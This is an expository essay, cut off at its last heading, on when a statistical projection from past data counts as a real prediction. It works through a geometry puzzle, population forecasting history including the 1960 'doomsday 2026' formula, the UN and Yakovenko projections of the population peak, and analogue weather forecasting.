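# When a statistical projection from past data is a meaningful prediction, and what subject knowledge has to supply

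## How a projection differs from a prediction

A projection is the result of a calculation that carries a pattern in past data forward in time. The method can be as simple as drawing a straight line through a few points or as complex as training a neural network on decades of measurements. A projection becomes a prediction, or forecast, when someone claims that events will actually turn out that way. Anyone with a series of numbers can make a projection, but a prediction also needs some reason to think that whatever produced the past numbers will go on working in the same way. People disagree about whether that reason has to come from knowledge of the subject, and about whether there is ever such a reason in human affairs.

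A geometry problem shows how a projection can fit every observed case and still be wrong. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the lines cut the disc into regions. The number of regions is largest when no three lines cross at the same spot. With the points placed that way, one point gives 1 region, two give 2, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. Doubling the count for each added point fits all five cases exactly and projects 32 regions for six points, but the true number is 31.

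| Points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 57 | 99 | 163 | 256 |
| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |

The correct rule comes from thinking about the lines. An empty disc is one region. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every older line that it crosses, so the total is one, plus the number of lines, plus the number of crossings. Every pair of points has one line. Every set of four points has one crossing, because the four are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross once. Writing C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, this gives

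regions = 1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4).

For six points the formula gives 1 + 15 + 15 = 31 regions, and for ten it gives 1 + 45 + 210 = 256, half of what doubling gives. The formula equals the sum of the first five numbers in a row of Pascal's triangle, and a complete row adds up to a power of two. Doubling works up to five points because the row has no more than five numbers, so the formula includes all of them. At six points the row has a sixth number, a 1, which the formula leaves out, so there are 31 regions instead of 32.

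The two rules agree exactly on the first five counts, so no measure of fit to those counts can distinguish between them, but the geometry determines which is correct. The projection of 32 was correct as arithmetic, since twice 16 is 32. The mistake was to claim that a circle with six points would follow the doubling rule.

### Why statistical offices use two words

The demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, traced the distinction between projection and prediction to an embarrassing forecasting error in the 1940s. P. K. Whelpton, the pioneer of official population forecasting, had called his figures for future years "estimates". Then the birth rate rose unexpectedly in the middle of the decade, and the figures were plainly wrong. Official agencies could not stop publishing them, because demand was strong, but they did not want the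 public to conclude that their censuses were just as unreliable. They solved the problem by calling the figures projections. A projection was the "working out of a set of stated assumptions", so nobody could blame the agency if the actual population turned out differently.

A projection has the form "if A, then X", while a forecast is the unconditional claim that X will happen. A projection is wrong only if the calculation contains an error, but a forecast is wrong if X doesn't happen. To turn a projection into a forecast, someone has to assert that A is true. In the US Census Bureau's 1982 projections, A included net immigration of 450,000 people every year, along with similar assumptions about births and deaths.

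Readers tend to ignore the condition attached to a projection and treat it as a prediction. According to Keyfitz, they reason that an agency would not publish numbers people couldn't use, or choose assumptions it thought unreasonable. He called the arrangement a useful fiction, since it protected the agencies while still giving users their numbers. By 1982 the United Nations had largely abandoned this fiction and was describing its middle series as the one more likely to occur.

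The fiction that projections are not predictions persists in Britain. ONS, the national statistics office, warns that its population projections of April 2026 are not forecasts, yet it points out that planners rely on them for health, education, pensions and the public finances. The projections assume long-term net migration of 230,000 people a year, down from 340,000 in the previous set. ONS also publishes 13 variants of the principal projection with other assumptions. Keyfitz said of such sets that a reader who picks the variant whose results he prefers might as well choose among random numbers.

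The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, calls the difference between a projection and a prediction "a distinction without difference". An article in The Conversation accuses modellers of using the word "projection" to escape responsibility, and it has good examples. The International Energy Agency's projections for renewable power were far too low eleven times in a row, because each assumed that costs would change only slowly. In 2015 the Pew Research Center projected that the Christian share of the US population would fall from 75 percent in 2010 to 66 percent in 2050, assuming that people would keep changing religion at existing rates. Pew's surveys of 2018 and 2019 already put the share at 65 percent. Even if the calculations contained no errors, these projections were little use to someone who wanted to know what would happen.

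Sometimes people need a conditional figure. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) projects that federal debt will reach 120 percent of GDP in 2036 if the laws on taxes and spending generally stay as they are. Those laws seldom stay the same. A single act of 2025 added $4.7 trillion to the projected deficits. But a calculation under existing law gives Congress a benchmark for measuring the cost of a proposed law, which is its stated purpose in CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*. The budget projections still involve some prediction, because they depend on an economic forecast.

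Climate science has a similar convention. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines a climate prediction as an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state, and a climate projection as an estimate of how it would respond to an assumed emissions scenario. The California Public Utilities Commission's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* reproduces these definitions. In the World Bank's glossary, a projection becomes a prediction when someone calls it "most likely".

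In machine learning, where an algorithm fits a model's rules to data, people use "prediction" even more loosely. Verstegen and Scheider (2023), in *Why the term prediction is overused*, point out that most "predictions" in spatial machine learning fill gaps between observations or label objects, and do not concern the future. They would rather call this interpolation or classification.

### Rehak's argument about social data

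In *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), a long critique of popular ideas about AI, Rainer Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, devotes one paragraph to whether machine learning can deliver predictions in the full sense. His argument has the following steps.

1. AI systems are statistical systems, which detect patterns and dependencies in existing data.
2. Those patterns always refer to the past.
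3. Mathematics can project them into the future.
4. Whether the projection amounts to a prediction depends on the subject area.
5. Where physical laws govern the data, as with weather, it can.
6. With social data it does so only "if the future will be exactly as the (data) past was". Societies follow no fixed laws, so there is no good reason to assume this, and complete data about the past would not change that.

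Rehak's own example is predictive policing (software that forecasts where crimes will occur), which a later section discusses. The first four steps seem right, and the circle is a small example of them, but the last step has a problem.

"Exactly as the past was" is more than any forecast needs, including a physical one. Weather forecasters do not wait for the atmosphere to return to a state it has been in before. They need the relation between what they can observe now and what happens next to stay the same, and this condition goes by the name of stability. Imagine a village in which, year after year, one in five of the women aged 20 to 35 has a baby. With 100 such women, the forecast is 20 births. If new housing brings their number to 150, the forecast becomes 30, a figure the village has never seen. The future is then unlike the past, and the forecast is still a good one as long as the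 rate of one in five persists. (Statisticians speak of stationarity when the probabilities themselves do not change over time. The yearly number of births in this village is not stationary, although the rate per woman is stable.)

A rate can also be stable enough for a short forecast but not for a long one. If the birth rate drifts down by 1 percent a year, births will be 1 percent below a forecast that ignores the drift next year, and about a quarter below it in thirty years. Keyfitz similarly held that "essentially we know" the population for the next five years, that nobody can know it for the 22nd century, and that forecasting proper covers the period in between.

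Both physical and social relations can be stable or unstable. If rainfall in the hills has predicted a river's flow for fifty years and then somebody builds a dam, the old statistical relation becomes useless, even though no law of nature has changed. People also work to make social life regular. Keyfitz argued that major institutions exist only to do this, and gave as examples timetables and stable communities, which let us foresee where a certain person will be at a certain time. Such regularities last only as long as the institutions behind them, which may be a week or a century.

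Rehak might answer that "exactly as the (data) past was" refers to the patterns and does not require events to repeat. On that reading the argument is weaker but much harder to dismiss: a projection from social data counts as a prediction only where there are grounds to expect the relevant relation to last through the forecast period, and the data alone do not provide those grounds. Whether such grounds exist has to be determined subject by subject, not for all of social life at once.

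### Can enough data replace theory?

Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of *Wired*, had taken nearly the opposite view in *The End of Theory* (2008), which held that very large collections of data were making the scientific method obsolete. He argued that scientists had needed models to connect one set of data with another, but could now use statistical algorithms and stop looking for models: "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." His examples included Google, which ranked web pages by counting incoming links, without knowing why one page was better than another. It also translated between languages without knowing them, and matched advertisements to pages without assumptions about either. Another example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced samples of sea water and air and inferred new species from unfamiliar stretches of DNA, while knowing next to nothing about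 the organisms.

Rehak considered human behaviour a hopeless case, but Anderson used it as his main example. He wanted to throw out every theory of it, from linguistics to sociology. He thought it did not matter why people do things, as long as companies could record what they did.

Most of these examples are not forecasts, however. Ranking a page, translating a sentence and recognising a species all concern things that already exist, and Verstegen and Scheider would call them classification. Placing an advertisement does involve the future, but only the next few moments. A company that collects new clicks all day can refit its statistics as often as it likes, so it can rely on a relation that holds for only a week. We can therefore learn little from these successes about a forecast that has to hold for ten years.

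The philosopher Mel Andrews gives a more general reply in *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025). The argument starts from the fact that machine learning is a form of induction, the step from a limited number of observations to a general rule. Since David Hume, in the 18th century, philosophers have accepted that observations alone never justify this step. However often the sun has risen, that doesn't make it certain to rise tomorrow. Induction also needs something from outside the data, if only the decision to count several experiences as instances of the same thing. Andrews finds such input at every stage of machine learning: formulating the problem, collecting and cleaning the data, designing and training the model, and deciding what counts as success.

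Andrews also draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, which state, roughly, that no learning method beats any other when averaged equally over all possible environments. For example, a machine that prints only 0s and 1s has printed 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. One learner guesses that the next digit will be the same as the last, and another guesses that it will be different. Half of all possible continuations begin with 1 and half with 0, so each learner is right half the time. The first does better only in a world where runs tend to continue, and believing that we live in such a world is already an assumption. The circle is another example, since countless rules produce 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then give different numbers.

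Andrews's main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A good deal of biology went into it before any training began, although people often cite it as a triumph of pure data. Its inputs include known structures of similar proteins and comparisons of related sequences. The comparisons help because amino acids that vary together across related proteins may well touch each other in the folded molecule.

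This refutes Anderson's claim, taken literally, but it relies on a very broad notion of theory that includes any domain knowledge or any way of conceiving the thing under study. Anderson could concede that somebody at Google decided to count links and still deny that Google needed a sociologist. Andrews also treats dependence on theory as all-or-nothing, but someone assessing a particular forecast would want to know what sort of theory it needs.

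### Three meanings of "theory first"

The demand that theory come before the statistics can mean at least three things, and some of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

In one sense, every forecast needs theory, because someone must decide what to measure and what to forecast. Rehak gives the example of air-quality sensors in a city. Before there are any data, someone has to choose which particle sizes to record, how high to mount the sensors and whether to put them in parks, in streets or near kindergartens. These choices can ruin a forecast, but good and bad forecasts both involve them, so we can't tell the two apart by whether theory was used in this way.

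The more demanding requirement, that theory must supply the equations, does not hold in general. Theory did supply the formula for the circle, and physicists have long built weather models from equations supplied by theory. But learned weather models, which are neural networks fitted to past records of the atmosphere, make useful forecasts without anyone writing the laws of motion into them. Anderson has the stronger argument on this point. Having the equations also does not guarantee a useful forecast if nobody can measure their inputs.

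Theory can also supply the reason to expect stability, and Rehak's argument depends on that reason once the demand for exact repetition is dropped. The reason may be a law of nature, an institution that nobody is about to abolish, or the slowness of change. People who will be 65 in twenty years are already 45, for example, and Keyfitz lists the growing number of pensioners among the things that forecasters got right and others disregarded. The forecaster has to know what the relation depends on, so as to notice if that is about to change, but doesn't need an equation for the behaviour. Someone who knows about the dam will distrust the old figures for the river on the day it opens, without having to wait for new figures to show the change.

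A long record can help justify treating a projection as a prediction. If a relation has held through booms, slumps and changes of government, that is some evidence that it does not depend on any of them. But the record covers only past conditions, so someone has to judge whether the coming period resembles them.

### Testing a forecast against a simpler one

Whatever reasons a forecaster gives, the results can be checked, and the rest of this reference uses four terms for doing so: baseline, skill, overfitting and out-of-sample test. If the village recorded 20, 23, 19, 22 and 21 births in five successive years, the simplest forecast for the sixth year is "no change", which gives 21. The average of the five years is also 21. A simple forecast like these, used for comparison, is called a baseline, and a method that cannot forecast more accurately than its baseline is not worth using.

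Skill measures by how much a method beats the baseline:

skill = 1 − (average error of the method ÷ average error of the baseline).

Suppose the next four years bring 24, 20, 22 and 26 births. The baseline of 21 misses by 3, 1, 1 and 5, or 2.5 on average. A second method, which tracks the number of young women in the village, forecasts 23, 21, 23 and 24. It misses by 1, 1, 1 and 2, or 1.25 on average, so its skill is 1 − 1.25/2.5 = 0.5, meaning it removes half of the baseline's error. A method with zero skill is no better than the baseline, and one with negative skill is worse. Even a method that is usually right can have negative skill. If something happens on one day in a hundred, a baseline forecast of "never" is right 99 percent of the time, so an elaborate system that is right 98 percent of the time has negative skill.

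Overfitting is the error of treating chance ups and downs as part of the pattern. A curve with enough adjustable numbers will pass through any data whatever. For the five years of births, a polynomial with five coefficients does it exactly, with no error at all. Extending that curve by one year comes down to a short sum:

5×21 − 10×22 + 10×19 − 5×23 + 20 = −20.

The model that fits the past data perfectly projects minus twenty births, which is impossible. Machine-learned models can have millions of adjustable numbers, so they can fail in the same way, though their errors are usually less obviously absurd.

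The standard protection is an out-of-sample test, in which the model is fitted to part of the data and its output is compared with the rest. For a forecast, the data held back should be the most recent, since otherwise the model would be fitted to data from after the years it is supposed to forecast. The birth curve would fail this test immediately.

But the circle upsets this neat picture. Apply the five-coefficient recipe to the first five counts of regions, and the same sum gives

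5×16 − 10×8 + 10×4 − 5×2 + 1 = 31,

which is correct. The true formula happens to be a polynomial with five coefficients, and only one such curve passes through five given points. So a procedure that is absurd for births is exactly right for regions, and the simple doubling rule, which most people would sensibly prefer, is wrong.

An out-of-sample test would have made matters worse by favouring doubling, which fails at six points. If we fit both kinds of rule to the first four counts, doubling correctly gives 16 for the fifth, while the polynomial gives 15. All five counts come from the range in which a row of Pascal's triangle has at most five numbers, and nothing in those counts shows that the range ends at five points.

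## World population and the curve that became infinite in November 2026

A formula for world population from 1960 failed in much the same way as the doubling rule for the circle, after it had seemed to hold for two thousand years. Its authors, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them with

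N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87, with a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date. The typical error was about 7 percent, which is small for figures that go back to the Roman Empire. As t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks to zero and N becomes infinite. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, a Friday, and the article appeared in the journal *Science* as *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. When that day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

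### Three ways for a population to grow

Without migration, a population grows each year by its size times its growth rate, which is the birth rate minus the death rate. If N is the population and a is the growth rate, then dN/dt = aN. The shape of the curve depends on how a changes as N grows.

If the per-capita growth rate a stays constant, growth is exponential, and the population doubles at equal intervals. No population can keep doubling in a limited space, so demographers turned to the logistic curve, in which a falls steadily as the population N grows, according to a = a₀ − a₁N. Growth stops when N reaches a₀/a₁. Fruit flies in milk bottles follow this curve fairly well, since every extra fly leaves less food for the others.

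Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite, that the growth rate rises with the population: a = a₀N^(1/k). Since their k came out so close to 1, we can take it as exactly 1, which gives dN/dt = a₀N². This is easiest to solve by looking at 1/N:

d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −a₀.

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year and must reach zero on some date t₀, when N becomes infinite. The equation for this line is 1/N = a₀(t₀ − t), which gives N = K/(t₀ − t), with K = 1/a₀. This is called hyperbolic growth.

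To compare the three, we can start each with 1 billion people and growth of 1 percent a year, and give the logistic curve a ceiling of 10 billion.

| Growth | Years to 2 billion | Years to 4 billion | Years to 8 billion | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 | 139 | 208 | no limit, but finite at every date |
| Logistic | 73 | 161 | 323 | levels off near 10 billion |
| Hyperbolic | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | infinite in year 100 |

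In the hyperbolic case each doubling uses up half of the time that is left. (Some people have fitted faster-than-exponential curves to AI progress too, which a later section discusses.)

Past figures are often a poor guide to choosing between such curves. Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, noted that the logistic has a plausible explanation in limited resources, yet fits historical populations hardly better than curves with no explanation. A hyperbola can fit them as well, although it can't describe the future for long.

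### How the formula fared after 1960

The table compares the formula's values, in billions, with a simple baseline and the actual population. The baseline starts at the 1960 population of 3.0 billion and grows by 1.8 percent a year, roughly the rate of the 1950s.

| Year | Formula | 1.8 percent a year | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
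| 2020 | 26.6 | 8.7 | 7.9 |

Over the last three dates the formula misses by 6.6 billion on average and the baseline by less than 0.4 billion, so the formula's skill is about −17. Almost all of the formula's error comes from 2020. For more than thirty years the formula did fairly well, and if anything it was too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 note *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway between the article and its doomsday. By 2000 the population had fallen well behind the formula.

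The relation behind the formula had stopped holding much earlier. The formula implies a growth rate of k/(t₀ − t), which is 1.9 percent for 1975 and 3.7 percent for 2000. The real growth rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.3 percent by 2000. A comparison of totals alone would have missed this for decades, because the real population was already above the curve. The doubling times also differed from the formula, which has the world reaching 2 billion people in 1933, 4 billion in 1980 and 8 billion in 2004, with the second doubling taking half as long as the first. The world actually reached those totals in 1927, 1974 and 2022, so the doublings took 47 and 48 years.

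### Why having a theory was not enough

The engineers who drew the curve had a theory of population growth, which they gave before the data. They argued that most animals compete with one another for food, so crowding hurts them, but that people can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole plays something like a two-person game against nature. A larger population would then be better at overcoming hazards and raising its standard of living, and so would grow faster. The theory fitted a record in which people had repeatedly found new ways to feed themselves. The engineers concluded that a principle that had worked for over 100 generations would work for at least three more, and that our descendants would not starve but would "be squeezed to death".

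The theory may well explain why a larger population could support more children, but it does not explain why parents would keep wanting them. Keyfitz described how schooling makes children more expensive and less useful to their parents, and spreads the idea of having few children and investing heavily in each. Schooling is surely one of the things a communicating society produces, so the process that was supposed to speed up growth could also slow it down, and the formula did not allow for that.

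Yakovenko (2025) refitted the curve in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, using estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. He found that the fast hyperbola applies only from about 1700, when the yearly increase quadrupled, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the relation had already changed once within the two millennia of data that were meant to show it was stable.

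To support their prediction, von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, with the evidence of his day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This measures only how closely the dates projected from older figures agree. It doesn't test whether the population will stay on the curve, and even the agreement depends on the choice of exponent. Johansen and Sornette, whose work Yakovenko discusses, fitted population data up to 2000 with doomsdays in 2030, 2040 and 2050 by setting k to 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* has an interactive version in which a doomsday around 2100 also gives a reasonable fit.

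Extended backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" explains that its assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back, but does not say when the assumption might lose its meaning in the future.

### The replies, and how seriously to take the date

The argument in *Science* began with *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), which appeared in the 24 March issue alongside a reply from von Foerster and his co-authors. The demographer Ansley Coale joined in that June, and von Foerster's group replied again. In April 1962 the group published *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*, a note on the terms that official agencies had been using to protect themselves.

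The subtitle of the original article makes the doomsday formula a projection, since the population would approach infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not believe the date and used the equation to draw attention to the danger of accelerating growth. He wanted a "peoplo-stat", some control on births that would hold the population at a chosen level, perhaps through heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The date had a margin of 5.5 years, too wide to justify naming an exact day. According to Yakovenko, the choice of Friday, 13 November was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

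The prediction of an infinite population was a joke, but "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also seriously claimed that growth would keep accelerating unless governments stepped in. It stated that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and expressed considerable confidence about the next three generations. The claim was wrong, because growth slowed in country after country, including many that never taxed or restricted large families.

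In 1960, a little biology would have been enough to set a limit on the curve, without any information about future attitudes. In *Future Of The Human Race*, a newspaper article of October 1961, the physicist Keay objected that the theory ignored the 15 to 20 years between a person's birth and that of their children. He expected the delay to postpone doomsday only slightly, but his objection is stronger than that. The highest national birth rates on record are around 50 a year per 1,000 people, so even if nobody died, a population could grow by at most about 5 percent a year. The formula's growth rate passes 5 percent in 2007 and 14 percent in 2020, so the curve had to break by then.

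### Following each generation forward

Demographers had long had a method that builds such facts in. Edwin Cannan used an early form of it in 1895, and Whelpton developed it in the 1920s and 1930s. It treats births, deaths and migration separately and keeps track of everyone's age. A group of people born in the same period is called a cohort, and the method is known as the cohort-component method. One round of it goes like this:

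1. Count the population by sex and age group.
2. Multiply each group by the share expected to survive the period, and move the survivors up to the next age group.
3. Multiply the number of women at each childbearing age by the birth rate at that age, and put the surviving babies in the youngest group.
4. Add the people expected to move in and subtract those expected to leave.
5. Start again from the new population.

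This small example counts only women under 80, in thousands, and assumes no migration. The women are divided into four twenty-year age groups, and each round lasts twenty years. In each round, 99, 97 and 85 percent of the women in the three younger groups, from youngest to oldest, survive to the next group. Women aged 20 to 39 at the start of a round have, on average, 0.9 daughters who are alive at its end in the low case and 1.3 in the high case.

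| Age | Now | In 20 years, low | In 20 years, high | In 40 years, low | In 40 years, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,300 | 891 | 1,287 |
| 20–39 | 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 891 | 1,287 |
| 40–59 | 900 | 970 | 970 | 960 | 960 |
| 60–79 | 600 | 765 | 765 | 825 | 825 |
| Total | 3,500 | 3,625 | 4,025 | 3,567 | 4,359 |

After twenty years the two cases have the same number of women in every age group over 20, because all of those women are already alive today. A pension fund could therefore use either column. The number of girls differs by 400,000, however, which matters to a school planner. After forty years those girls are potential mothers, and the gap in the total has doubled. In the low case, the population grows for the first twenty years even though women have too few daughters to replace themselves, because the older groups fill up with people from larger generations.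 Demographers call this momentum, and no curve for the total would show it.

The method's forecasts are therefore only as accurate as the birth rates someone supplies. In many of today's rich countries, fertility, the number of children women have, fell without interruption from about 1870 to 1935. Keyfitz recalled that forecasting was straightforward then, since it seemed safe to assume that last year's decline would continue. Demographers usually explained the decline by the demographic transition, in which modernization lowers first the death rate and later the birth rate. By the 1930s they thought the transition was complete, and they had no idea what would follow. *Can Theory Improve Population Forecasts?* (Keyfitz 1982) describes the forecasts of the 1930s and 1940s as "grossly low". The baby boom surprised forecasters, who were slow to accept it even when it was well under way. They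 also forecast too few people in poor countries, where death rates fell much faster in the 1950s and 1960s than they had expected.

### Keyfitz's search for a useful theory

By 1982 demographers had written thousands of articles on why people have children. Keyfitz went through the main theories to see which could improve a forecast, and found very little that would help. He didn't think the theories were false, and he found several convincing.

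Theories about births usually replaced one unknown with another. Births rise in prosperous times and fall in depressions, so knowing people's incomes twenty years from now would help to forecast births, but the economy is harder to forecast than the population. Literacy, income equality and women's wages would also have to be forecast. Ambition is even harder to use, because it is difficult to measure in the first place. Many scholars believed that couples in the 19th century had fewer children so that those few could rise in the world, but a forecaster would need a measure of ambition that did not rely on family size, and would then have to forecast it.

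Other theories didn't specify the timing. Births in poor countries would surely fall once deaths had fallen, but Keyfitz pointed out that if this took thirty years instead of five, the later population could be more than twice as large. Sometimes two causes had opposite effects. The economist Richard Easterlin had attributed the baby boom to the small number of people born in the 1930s, who had little competition for college places and jobs and felt well off enough to have large families. Keyfitz firmly believed this explanation, which implied that births would rise in the 1980s, when the small generations of the 1960s would become parents. But women were also taking up careers, which implied fewer births, and he could not tell which effect would be stronger.

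Even asking women how many children they planned to have did little to help forecasters. Most children are born within a decade of marriage, so the answers cover only a short period, and women tend to answer as if present conditions will last. Forecasters failed to predict the turning points from these surveys, and they can't predict them by extending the curve.

So Keyfitz went back to extrapolation and wrote that demographers "cannot afford to be ashamed" of it. An observed regularity is good enough for a forecast as long as it continues, even if nobody can explain it. He still trusted demographers more than other people to extrapolate, because their reading had sharpened their judgement, but he admitted that nobody could identify the step in the calculation that used the theory.

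He seems right about theories of why people have children, but his conclusion takes a good deal of other subject knowledge for granted. People grow a year older every year, and only women of certain ages give birth. These facts are so familiar that they scarcely count as theory, yet the cohort method depends on them, and the doomsday formula went wrong partly because it left them out. They help because the main input they require, the number of people now alive at each age, can be counted today, unlike income in twenty years.

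### A peak in 2030 or in the 2080s?

The quarrel between curve-fitters and demographers has started again, this time over when the world's population will begin to shrink. Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, looks at 1/N, which falls in a nearly straight line from 1800 to 2000 and would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 the data bend away from the line. He describes the bend with a formula that physicists use for curves that approach each other without crossing. Near the peak it is

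N = C / √((t₀ − t)² + τ²).

The additional term τ², with τ = 32 years, keeps the denominator above zero, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion and then declines instead of becoming infinite in 2030. On a hyperbola, a population takes less and less time to grow substantially. Yakovenko argues that this can't continue once that time is comparable with a human lifetime, so the curve has to bend.

The curve fits the past well, but the decline comes from the choice of formula. The formula is symmetrical, so the population falls as fast as it rose, and by 2062 it is back to 5.82 billion, the curve's value for 1998. Another physicist, Sergei Kapitza, had modified the same hyperbola differently and got a population that levels off and never declines. Yakovenko rejects that version because growth would have to be fastest at t₀, when his straight line reaches zero in 2030, but growth has been slowing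 since about 2000. That is a fair objection to Kapitza's curve, but it isn't evidence for a symmetrical fall, for which there are no data.

The fall looks close to impossible without a catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year, and the number will increase as populations age. If it averages 80 million, some 2.6 billion people will die between 2030 and 2062. For the population to shrink by 2.4 billion in that time, only about 150 million babies could be born in all 32 years, and about 130 million are now born every year. The peak is also doubtful, because Yakovenko's data end with 8.062 billion people in 2023, and at the present increase of around 70 million a year, the total would have passed his maximum by early 2026.

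The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It applies the cohort method to each country separately, taking birth and death rates from statistical models of how those rates have changed there and elsewhere. Much of the growth up to the middle of the century is momentum and hardly depends on these models, but the date of the peak depends on them because most of the women who will give birth in the 2060s and 2070s have not been born. The medium projection assumes that fertility will keep falling where it is high and recover slightly where it is very low.

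That recovery may never come. Yakovenko points out that the UN has been moving its projected peak closer to the present, and he expects this to continue. In his view, a delay of a decade or two beyond 2030 would make little difference on the scale of human history. Wyman, however, observed in *The Projection Problem* that past projections had alternated between far too low and far too high. He argued that we have little reason to project that fertility will keep falling, because we do not understand why it is falling. Fertility has kept falling since he wrote, from about 2.7 children per woman in 2003 to below 2.3 twenty years later. Those birth rates make a peak well before the 2080s seem quite possible, but the hyperbola is not evidence for it.

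## Weather forecasts from past records, physical equations and neural networks

Most of the people who will be alive in twenty years are alive now, so a demographer can start by counting them, just as a weather forecaster starts by measuring today's atmosphere. Both then need a rule for projecting the present forward. Meteorologists have taken theirs from old weather charts, the laws of physics and, since about 2022, neural networks fitted to decades of past weather. Because all three are used to forecast the same atmosphere, comparing them is a good way to find out how much physics adds to the data. Rehak trusted weather forecasts because of physical laws, but earthquakes obey such laws too and are still hard to forecast.

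### Looking for a day like today

The purest projection uses no physics. The forecaster searches the archive for an analogue, a day whose weather closely resembled today's, and forecasts whatever came next. According to Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues in *The prediction of future from the past* (2012), forecasters worked roughly this way until the First World War, relying on their memory of similar patterns. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried the method systematically with old charts and found that it did not work.

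Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, explained why, as part of a reply to Anderson's claim that data could replace theory. The method depends on two assumptions that people seldom state: that similar situations develop in similar ways, and that a system will go on behaving as it has behaved, which is the stability condition. Both seem safe for the atmosphere over a few days. But the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had warned in the 19th century that "the same antecedents never again concur", so a forecaster can only hope for a near match, and the archive may not contain one.

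How long the search takes depends on how many things have to match. Suppose one number, such as the temperature, described the weather completely, and a match meant coming within 5 percent of its range. About one past record in 20 would do. With two independent numbers it would be one in 400, and with D of them one in 20^D. A theorem by the mathematician Mark Kac turns this into a waiting time: on average, the time between visits to a region is one divided by the probability of being there. So

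records needed ≈ (1/e)^D,

where e is the precision and D is the number of effective dimensions, meaning the number of independent quantities it takes to distinguish the states that the system actually gets into. For a precision of 5 percent this gives:

| Effective dimensions | Records needed | Time to collect them at four a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 days |
| 3 | 8,000 | 5.5 years |
| 6 | 64 million | 44,000 years |
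| 10 | 10 trillion | 7 billion years |

Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, estimate that the atmosphere has between 1,000 and 10,000 dimensions. At 1,000 dimensions, the number of past records needed for a forecast has about 1,300 digits.

The formula gives the growth of the requirement and not the actual count, as a simulation by Cecconi and colleagues makes clear. They used a toy atmosphere invented by Lorenz, a ring of N numbers that stand for some quantity, such as temperature, at N places around a circle of latitude. Each number changes according to

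dXₙ/dt = Xₙ₋₁(Xₙ₊₁ − Xₙ₋₂) − Xₙ + F.

The first term is the influence of neighbouring places, the second is friction, and F is a constant push. The system has about 3.1 effective dimensions with 21 places and about 6.6 with 20, although more variables usually mean more dimensions. At 3.1 dimensions, about 10² records were enough to find a match within 1 percent. At 6.6 dimensions, Hosni and Vulpiani say, it takes at least 10⁹ records. The simulation stopped at 10⁷, which was too few, so the 10⁹ figure is presumably itself a projection along the fitted line.

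Taken literally, the formula gives 100^3.1 records in the easier case, or about 1.6 million, some 16,000 times as many as the simulation needed, because it leaves out a constant that depends on the system and on how one measures distance. It does give the ratio between the two cases. Going from 3.1 to 6.6 dimensions multiplies the requirement by 100^3.5, or ten million, which is the step from 10² to 10⁹. Dividing the last row of the table by 16,000 would still leave a requirement of more than 400,000 years of records.

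Tides are an exception. They are chaotic in detail, but records of water levels show only three or four effective dimensions. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin and George Darwin predicted them well by adding together 10 or 20 regular waves. They took the frequencies of the waves from astronomy and fitted only the sizes to past water levels at the harbour in question. Laplace's equations for the tides were no use on their own, because nobody could describe the coasts and sea floor well enough to solve them.

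The analogue method therefore fails for weather even though the relation it relies on is stable. Weather follows the same physical laws now as it did in 1950, but a forecaster cannot look up tomorrow's weather in the archive because no past day in it matches today closely enough.

### Forecasting with the equations

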